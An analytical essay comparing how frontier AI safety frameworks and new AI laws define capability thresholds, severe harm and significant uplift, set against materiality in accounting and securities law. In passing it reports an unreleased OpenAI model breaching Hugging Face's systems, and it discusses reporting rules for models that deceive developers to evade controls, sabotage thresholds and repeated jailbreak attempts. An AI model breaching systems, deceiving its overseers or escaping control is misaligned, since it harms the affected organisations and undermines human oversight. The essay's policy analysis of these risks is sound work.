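# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Define Significant Uplift and Severe Harm, Compared with Materiality in Auditing and Securities Law

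## What thresholds and materiality are for

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, tests for and limits the most serious risks from its models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that would call for stronger safeguards or further review. Materiality, a much older idea from accounting and securities law, is the test of whether an error or omission in a company's published information would matter to a reasonable person who uses that information.

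Thresholds and materiality serve a similar purpose. A large company's accounts nearly always contain some errors, and a capable model will nearly always be of some use to someone with bad intentions. Auditors and AI developers can't respond fully to every such problem, so both need a way to decide which ones are big enough to count.

### From a harm to a safeguard

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the first one that September. The practice spread with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether its models had breached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model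 if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a METR survey, counted twelve published frameworks. All but three, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, contained capability thresholds.

Thresholds have since entered the law, though in both California and the European Union the developer still writes them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

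A typical framework links a harm to prevent, a capability that could cause it, a test for that capability, a decision about the results, and a safeguard. The developer has to reason backwards from the harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reprints a passage in which Google DeepMind describes looking for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could produce severe harm, then setting the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Companies differ on how much harm is "severe" and on how much uplift (added ability to do harm) a model must give someone before the uplift is "significant".

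OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went through the whole chain in 2026 with a model called Astra. The harm at issue was severe damage through cyberattacks, and the capability was defined by the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model meets this threshold if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. On August 7 the company determined, on preliminary evidence, that Astra might be that capable. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then monitored Astra whenever it ran with tools, applied the strictest level of security to Astra work, and paused many training and evaluation jobs until they could meet the new standard. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced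 in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first to do so.

OpenAI tightened security before it had a firm finding. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and reported great cost and delay to its research. Not all of this was due to the threshold, because some of the new controls followed a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, a developer that finds a threshold crossed creates a lot of work for itself and may also delay a product.

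That is one reason to fix the threshold before anyone has seen the test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up, gives others in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Safeguards against biological or cyber threats can take a long time to build, so a developer needs to know early what will trigger them. Outsiders can also hold a company to a written threshold. Without one, the Forum argues, safety decisions become ad hoc and a model's benefits are harder to weigh against its risks.

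### The main frameworks and their versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. The thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out safeguards it plans to provide whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

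Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3 of the framework in September 2025, and version 3.1 followed on April 17, 2026. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, which let the company spot less extreme risks sooner. Once a model reaches a relevant critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching the model externally. The safety case is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models advanced enough at machine learning research, the company extends the review to large-scale internal use.

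Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025 and covered in METR's survey that December, starts from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. A model reaches the framework's highest threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, and Meta commits to stopping development if it cannot mitigate the risk.

OpenAI's framework is the least settled of the four. Version 2, from April 2025, has two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then also apply during development. On the day of the August announcement about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI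 was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

The later posts suggest where the rewrite is heading. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and mentions that a framework to codify this is in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) covers safeguards at each stage from research through internal use to release. If every large training run requires documentation, crossing a threshold matters somewhat less, because the developer would have to argue that the run is safe either way.

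### What makes an error material

Suppose a furniture retailer reports a yearly profit before tax of $10 million, but a clerk has entered a $400 delivery bill twice, so the reported profit is $400 too low. Nobody deciding whether to buy the company's shares or lend it money would act differently on learning this, so the error is immaterial. If the staff had instead counted one warehouse twice, and the accounts included $3 million of sofas that do not exist, the true profit would be about $7 million. A lender or shareholder would want to know that, so the error would be material. Accountants call both errors misstatements, whether they were accidental or deliberate.

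A small amount can still matter. If the $400 was a bribe to a fire inspector, readers may care about it a good deal because of what it shows about the people running the company. Accountants call such a circumstance a qualitative factor.

Materiality makes audits affordable, because an auditor can give an opinion on the accounts without checking every entry. It also spares readers many trivial corrections. In US securities law, it limits what a company is liable for. Investors generally can't win a fraud claim over a false statement or an omission unless it was material, which courts judge by whether a reasonable investor would consider it important.

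### Bright lines and judgment standards

Both fields could try to settle these questions with a bright line, such as a speed limit. A bright line is a fixed rule, often a number, that decides a case without further judgment. A judgment standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states what matters and leaves someone to decide whether a particular case meets it.

A fixed threshold, such as a speed limit, tells people in advance what is allowed and is easy to check. But it doesn't adjust to conditions such as fog, and people go right up to it. If auditors accepted every error below a fixed sum, a manager who wanted to make the accounts look better could keep each error just under that sum. A judgment standard makes this much harder, because the auditor can consider the pattern of errors and the motive behind them. But two careful people can apply the same standard to the same facts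 and disagree, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a judgment was honest or merely convenient.

The closest thing to a bright line for AI is a threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Training compute is easy to measure, but the Frontier Model Forum considers it an imperfect guide to danger because better algorithms now let developers reach risky capabilities with less of it. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small dangerous model and include a large harmless one, and the Forum would use it only as a first filter.

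A developer could instead set the threshold on risk itself, as a probability of a given amount of harm. Aviation regulators do this when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have accident data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have little of either, so a numerical limit on risk would look precise but rest on very rough estimates. The Forum presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise, more directly related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

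Most capability thresholds rely on judgment. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but it doesn't quantify "significantly". In a passage that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reprints, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores. Anthropic acknowledges the drawbacks of its approach, writing that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

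A threshold can include a number without being a bright line. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. To apply it, someone has to estimate what the normal rate would have been without AI's help, and how much of the gain came from automation rather than extra staff or computing power.

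This difficulty arose in 2026, when Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it had not. On November 10 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. With estimates this rough, the difference between 1.97 and 2 can hardly determine whether the threshold had been met, so people had to judge that themselves.

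### Who decides, by what test, and when

Anthropic made that November statement in an amended prospectus, the document a company files for investors before it sells shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law requires companies to disclose material facts in a prospectus, so a finding about an AI safety threshold reached the public through a document subject to the materiality standard. Both fields have to settle who decides whether something is big enough to count, by what test, and when.

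In accounting, the company's managers first judge what is material. An outside auditor then judges it again, and a regulator or court may reopen the question years later. All of them are supposed to take the view of a reasonable outsider who relies on the accounts, and they are usually judging an error that already exists.

AI companies make most of the decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Explicit approval from both is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's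 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted", and the Trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic counts a report as significantly redacted if the cuts remove what "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" and leave readers of the public version unable to judge its conclusions. The first of these conditions is nearly the same as the legal test of materiality, with a researcher in place of the investor. But Anthropic applies it to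 what it tells the public about a risk, and has no similar reasonable-outsider test for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A developer writes its threshold before the model exists, applies it once the test results are in, and can revise it in between or afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A finance director who finds that $3 million of sofas are missing can argue that the error is immaterial, but cannot change what "material" means, because standard-setters, regulators and courts define it.

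## How much harm counts as severe

AI companies mostly write their own definitions of severe harm, and the definitions differ widely. xAI counts just over a hundred deaths as severe, while Anthropic describes something closer to the breakdown of global systems. Lawmakers have set their own numerical thresholds, including a casualty figure lower than any company had chosen for itself.

### The companies' definitions

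OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined "catastrophic risk" as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", but did not specify how many. Version 2 (April 2025) changed "many individuals" to thousands of people, kept the financial figure and replaced the term "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European law. The company still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. If "thousands" of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework* means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at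 least $200 billion, its threshold is about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no general numerical threshold for severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, and covers statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. Some of the individual thresholds are a little more concrete. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. For sabotage by AI systems, the criterion is whether the sabotage could permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, rather than a casualty count.

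Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, distinguishes two grades of harm but sets no numerical threshold for either. Critical Capability Levels are for risks of "severe" harm, and the newer Tracked Capability Levels are for harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary explains the levels but doesn't define "severe" or "significant". The difference matters because Google requires a safety case only for models at a critical level. Google also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model that could help with cyberattacks causing significant but not severe harm would reach none of its cyber thresholds.

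In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which generally defines a catastrophic outcome as one with devastating and potentially irreversible effects on humanity. The specific outcomes Meta lists are less extreme. One is a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes "significant financial loss", and Meta's scenario for it could be an attacker holding a single company to ransom or stealing its most important intellectual property. That would be terrible for the company, but it is hard to see it as devastating for humanity. The list seems a better guide than the definition to what Meta would treat as catastrophic.

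xAI does give a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote its line for misuse: more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

### The legal definitions

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three conditions for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. The developer's work on the model, or its use or release,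 must also "materially contribute" to the harm.

Legislators lowered the casualty figure while drafting the law. A California Assembly committee analysis listed it as more than 100 people in one draft, and a later Assembly analysis listed it as more than 50. The final law kept the earlier draft's financial figure of $1 billion.

The word "material" appears twice in the definition, which also requires the risk itself to be "foreseeable and material". The legislature did not define the word in either place. A court applying the law might well look to fields where the word has a longer history.

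California also sets some much lower thresholds for reporting incidents. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if it loses control of a frontier model and someone is hurt or killed as a result. The same rule applies, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

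New York has largely copied California. The New York State Senate's amending bill replaced the entire original article on frontier models with a new one that uses the same figures as California, 50 people and $1 billion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The list of reportable incidents also appears similar, based on the definition reproduced in IRMI's guide for the insurance industry, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

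The EU's AI Act sets no casualty figure for "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on areas such as health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's threshold for a "serious incident" is much lower, since one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to track and report such incidents.

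### One event under every definition

Suppose a man with little training gets expert-level help from an AI model, makes a chemical weapon and releases it in a railway station. Seventy people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and property damage comes to $600 million.

| Text | Term | Wording | 70 deaths and $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "severe harm or death of many individuals"; "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" | Unclear |
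| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage"; "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Systemic risk | "greater than 50 fatalities"; "$1 billion of property damages or losses" | Yes, on deaths |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No |
| Google, 2026 | Severe harm; significant harm | "significant but not severe" for the lower grade; neither word defined | Unclear |
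| Meta, 2026 | Catastrophic outcome | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity" | Unclear |
| xAI, quoted by Stelling and colleagues | Line for misuse | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | No |
| California, text from AGORA | Catastrophic risk | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"; over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, on deaths |
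| New York, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Same figures as California | Yes, on deaths |
| European Union | Systemic risk; serious incident | No figure for the risk; one death for the incident | Serious incident: yes |

The attack meets California's definition because either figure is enough. If it had killed 40 people and seriously injured 30, it would still count in California, because the state adds deaths and serious injuries together. But it would fall short of the figure in OpenAI's 2026 document, which mentions only deaths. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", which doesn't exclude smaller harms, and the company has to obey the statute anyway.

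The attack falls far short of OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. The death toll is below the threshold by a factor of nearly 30, and the damage by a factor of more than 300.

xAI's line is a near miss on both counts, and a slightly odd one. If a hundred deaths and $1 billion are equally bad, then each death is equivalent to $10 million. On that exchange rate the 70 deaths are worth $700 million, and with the property damage the attack comes to $1.3 billion, comfortably over the line. But the definition treats deaths and damage as alternatives and never adds them up. So do all the other numerical definitions. An event can therefore fail both halves of a test and still be worse than another event that passes one half.

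One of the outcomes Meta lists is the spread of known "medium-impact" chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. That sounds a lot like this attack, but Meta doesn't define "medium impact", so it's unclear whether the attack would count. If a cyberattack had caused the same $600 million in losses, that would surely be a significant financial loss. Most people would call 70 deaths at least "significant", but we can only guess whether Google would call them "severe".

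A "no" in the last column applies to the attack, not necessarily to the model. If an amateur used a model to kill 70 people with a chemical weapon, a better-organised group might use it to kill thousands. The model could therefore meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's threshold for known weapons even though the attack was too small to meet it.

### What the numbers leave out

A severity threshold specifies how large a harm must be but not how likely. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 2,000 people, and another has a 50% chance of contributing to one that kills 70. The expected number of deaths is higher for the second model (35, compared with 20), but OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm would cover only the first. Securities law, by contrast, sometimes weighs an event's probability together with its magnitude.

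Some of the texts refer to probability. Google defines its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale", and OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under California's law, the risk must be "foreseeable and material". But none of them gives a figure, so a reader can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would be too high.

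The single-incident rule in California and New York also excludes harm spread across many small incidents. If a model helps 30 unconnected people carry out attacks that kill five people each, 150 people die, but no incident comes near the threshold of 50. Similarly, if a model helps criminals defraud 40,000 victims of $50,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were 40,000 separate incidents. Meta avoids the problem by listing large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome in their own right. OpenAI's 2025 definition has no single-incident rule either, but its threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would take a great many small attacks to reach it.

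Even within one incident, someone has to judge how responsible the model was. California requires a material contribution and excludes information that people could already find, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind. New York's original bill was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which it explains as being a "material factor" in the outcome, but "material" is as hard to interpret as "substantially". In the railway station example, the attacker had expert help from the model but also needed chemicals, equipment and considerable determination, so people could reasonably disagree about how much of the result to attribute to the model.

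Slow harms are the hardest to fit into these definitions. To be a main category in OpenAI's 2025 framework, a risk has to be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people feel the harm at once or can't feasibly prevent or repair it. Meta uses the same criterion. It accepts that gradual or partly repairable harms are still serious, but leaves them to its other safety processes. This makes the framework easier to apply, since it is much simpler to test whether a model can help with a bomb than whether it will damage public debate over ten years. But Meta's list of risks that need more research includes people gradually losing the ability to oversee AI systems as organisations come to depend on them and human skills fade, and nobody could say exactly when that loss became a catastrophe.

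Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. It argues that harms from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society has ways to defend itself, and gives these as reasons against very costly security. OpenAI's 2026 document also covers manipulation, but OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### Do companies say how much risk they accept?

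The most detailed attempt to check this came in December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary treatment. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

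Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The scores were even worse for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others got less than 10%. Most companies described, at least roughly, what they wanted to prevent, but none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI got 10% on that criterion because it had quantified severe harm but hadn't explained how probable such harm would have to be to become unacceptable. Nearly every company scored zero on explaining how it set its tolerance, for example by asking the public or outside experts.

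These scores measure something slightly different from precision. Meta scored highest for describing its tolerance in words, with 75%, because it had listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area. xAI got 50%, partly because it had set no tolerance for loss of control. But a reader can tell from xAI's framework whether 70 deaths would count, and can't from Meta's. The study also gives credit for having a tolerance whether or not it is sensible, so a company could in principle score well with a limit of a million deaths. Its scores are based on public documents, and what a company does in private may be better or worse. SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third.

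Several of the documents have changed since the study, which covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's first framework. The study's main complaint still applies because the current Anthropic, Google and Meta texts have no numerical tolerance either.

### What a numerical tolerance would look like

Stelling and colleagues based their standard on a 2025 proposal by Campos and others. Under that proposal, a company first states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge, and a measurable target for its safeguards. If the model reaches the danger sign, the safeguards must meet their target, and the company must use risk modelling to show that this keeps the total risk below the stated maximum. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses.

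For example, a company might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths. If its experts estimate that the chance would be 1 in 100 without safeguards, the safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 100, so no more than 1% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded can get past them.

For the company in the example, a target of a 1% success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, would not be enough on its own. An attacker can try again, and with a 1% chance on each independent attempt, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The company would need a much lower rate per attempt, or some way to notice and ban people who keep trying. Stelling and colleagues mention a figure like 1% as an example of the kind of target no company had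 set.

The 1 in 100 figure is the weak point because it suffers from the same lack of data that led the Frontier Model Forum to prefer capability thresholds. If the true figure were 1 in 10, the safeguards would have to be ten times better. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it settles for, and outsiders can't easily examine it. A written figure would also make it obvious if the company later relaxed its standards. That seems right as far as it goes. Even a very rough number would let people argue about the estimate, which they can't do with the word "acceptable".

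### How high to set the bar

OpenAI says it set the threshold at thousands of deaths so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its other safety measures address many harms below that threshold.

It also makes sense to set a lower threshold for requiring paperwork than for halting development. At the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. If a company had to do that whenever a model might contribute to 50 deaths, it might never develop anything, since cars and medicines would fail the same test. California only requires a developer to publish a framework, assess its models, and report serious incidents, which it can do without stopping work.

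A high threshold for severe harm excludes many serious disasters. Disasters that kill dozens of people are far more common than those that kill thousands, and the first serious AI disaster is unlikely to be one of the largest. Aviation regulators would call a crash that killed 70 people catastrophic, and they investigate much smaller accidents and near misses because doing so helps prevent large ones. A company that reserves its most careful analysis for risks of thousands of deaths may miss a similar chance to learn from smaller incidents.

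OpenAI's definition of severe harm dropped from thousands of deaths in its 2025 framework to about 50 in its 2026 document, but some of its descriptions of dangerous capability barely changed. The 2026 middle tier for biological and chemical weapons has practically the same wording as the 2025 High threshold, and the top tier for cyberattacks has practically the same wording as the 2025 Critical threshold. Perhaps these descriptions were already cautious enough for both definitions, since someone with the ability to make a known biological weapon might kill nobody, 50 people, or 5,000. But it's also possible that the severity figure has little influence on where the thresholds go, and mainly affects which kinds of risk a company decides to look at.

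A lower grade of harm with lighter duties would be a reasonable answer to many of these worries, and Google's tracked levels provide one. OpenAI has ended up with something similar by keeping two documents with different numbers. OpenAI's version is easier to check because a reader can compare 70 deaths with thresholds of 50 and of thousands. Outsiders cannot tell where Google's "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins unless the company publishes a figure or at least a few examples.

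## How much help from an AI model counts as significant

Someone planning an attack with an AI model could also get help from a library, a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. So under most misuse thresholds, a model counts as dangerous only if it makes the attack easier than it would be without the model. To describe this uplift, a threshold needs to specify who gets the help, what task it is for, what the person could have done without the model (the baseline), and how big the difference has to be. Companies usually describe the task and often the person, and some give a baseline. Most describe the size of the difference only with an adverb or an adjective such as "significant".

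### The thresholds in four parts

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the company was still judging Astra by the 2025 wording of its *Preparedness Framework*, although it was planning to revise the framework. This section therefore uses OpenAI's 2025 thresholds alongside the current ones from the other three companies.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Task | Baseline | How much help |
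|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | None given | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "Novice" actors | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
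| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or produce a threat with no human involved | None given | "enable", or does the work itself |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not specified | Scale up cyber operations | "existing bottlenecks" | "removes" them |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody | Attack well-protected systems in new ways | None given | Does the work itself |
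| Google, chemical to nuclear | "low to medium resourced actors" | "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google, cyber | Not specified | "high impact cyber attacks" | No generative AI | "sufficient uplift" for the same result |
| Meta, chemical and biological | Small low-skill cells, up to expert groups with extensive resources | Make known or novel agents | No general-purpose AI | "substantially contribute" |
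| Meta, cyber | Not specified | Break into networks, exploit unknown flaws, run scams | No frontier AI | "significantly less cost and/or time" |

Cyberattacks are missing from Anthropic's rows because none of its four thresholds is about them.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe novices by their training, and Google describes them by their resources. A virologist with no money would fit only Google's description, and a rich group of amateurs would fit only the other. The choice matters because the same answer from a model can help one person a great deal and another not at all. Clear advice on a laboratory technique might keep a chemistry graduate from giving up, but a professor would already know it, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory might not be able to follow it. A claim of significant uplift is therefore hard to interpret unless the company specifies whose abilities it has in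 mind.

The frameworks also cover different tasks. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers both getting a weapon and using it, whereas OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating one. On a literal reading, a model that helped with production but not release could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google doesn't describe its reference scenarios in the framework. Meta summarises its scenarios but leaves out the individual steps, because it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. That caution is reasonable, since a full list of steps could help an attacker, but without one outsiders can't check whether a company has tested the whole task or only the easy parts.

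A few thresholds use no adverb and instead describe a task the model has to do. Anthropic asks whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to complete a project that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. One of Meta's cyber scenarios involves software flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month, on average, to find. The Critical cyber threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra involves no human helper or beneficiary, so there is no uplift to measure. People can still argue about which systems count as "hardened" and how many count as "many", but they can settle much of that argument by looking at what the model did, rather than imagining what someone would have done without it.

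### Agreement on the non-expert

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the biological thresholds of the Forum's six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found slight variations on one idea. Each company asked whether a model could significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and regards it as an emerging consensus in the industry and among biosafety specialists.

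According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help for low-skilled people who want biological weapons. Several also had thresholds for helping experts, but these varied more. The companies had also read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which risks to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Agreement on a threshold among six companies that borrow from each other is weaker evidence for it than if they had reached it independently.

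The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies describe the size of the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that these words are ambiguous, so each developer has to use its own judgment. This makes it hard to compare one company's finding with another's, and the Forum suggests that the industry agree on what "significant" means. The thresholds in force in 2026 still use much the same words.

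The tests have the same ambiguity. The Forum lists tasks that could indicate non-expert uplift, such as helping to acquire materials or troubleshooting protocols, and recommends checking whether a model does them "significantly better" than other resources. A developer that doesn't know how much help is significant will have the same difficulty with each task.

The Forum cautions that knowledge may not be enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It would therefore use the non-expert threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more assessment or stronger safeguards.

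Cyber thresholds have not converged in the same way. OpenAI defines its threshold by bottlenecks, Meta by cost and time, and Google by expected harm. In a later document, OpenAI rewrote its High threshold as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which names a beneficiary for the first time but adds another vague adjective. The lack of convergence may partly be because cyberattacks are already common. A model can do a lot of damage by helping existing criminals do more of what they already do, so the typical worry isn't that a novice will do something only experts could do before.

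### Three ways to calculate uplift

To replace the adverb with a number, a company would first have to choose what to measure. Let *p₀* be the chance that an attempted attack succeeds without the model, and *p₁* the chance with it. Let *N* be the number of attempts and *H* the average harm per successful attack.

- Uplift as a ratio: *p₁* ÷ *p₀*
- Uplift as a difference: *p₁* − *p₀*
- Added expected harm: *N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*

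Suppose one model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and another raises it from 20% to 40%, perhaps because it helps a more skilled group. In both cases there are ten attempts, and each success kills 1,000 people.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 2,000 |

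A company that set its threshold at a ratio of 2.5 would put strong safeguards on the first model and none on the second, even though the second adds ten times as many expected deaths. The ratio ranks the models in the wrong order because the same increase in probability produces a higher ratio when the starting probability is lower. Going from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundredfold increase, but it adds very little risk unless there are a great many attempts or each success is extraordinarily harmful. If the attack was impossible before, the ratio is undefined, which is a problem because the field is so concerned with new kinds of threat.

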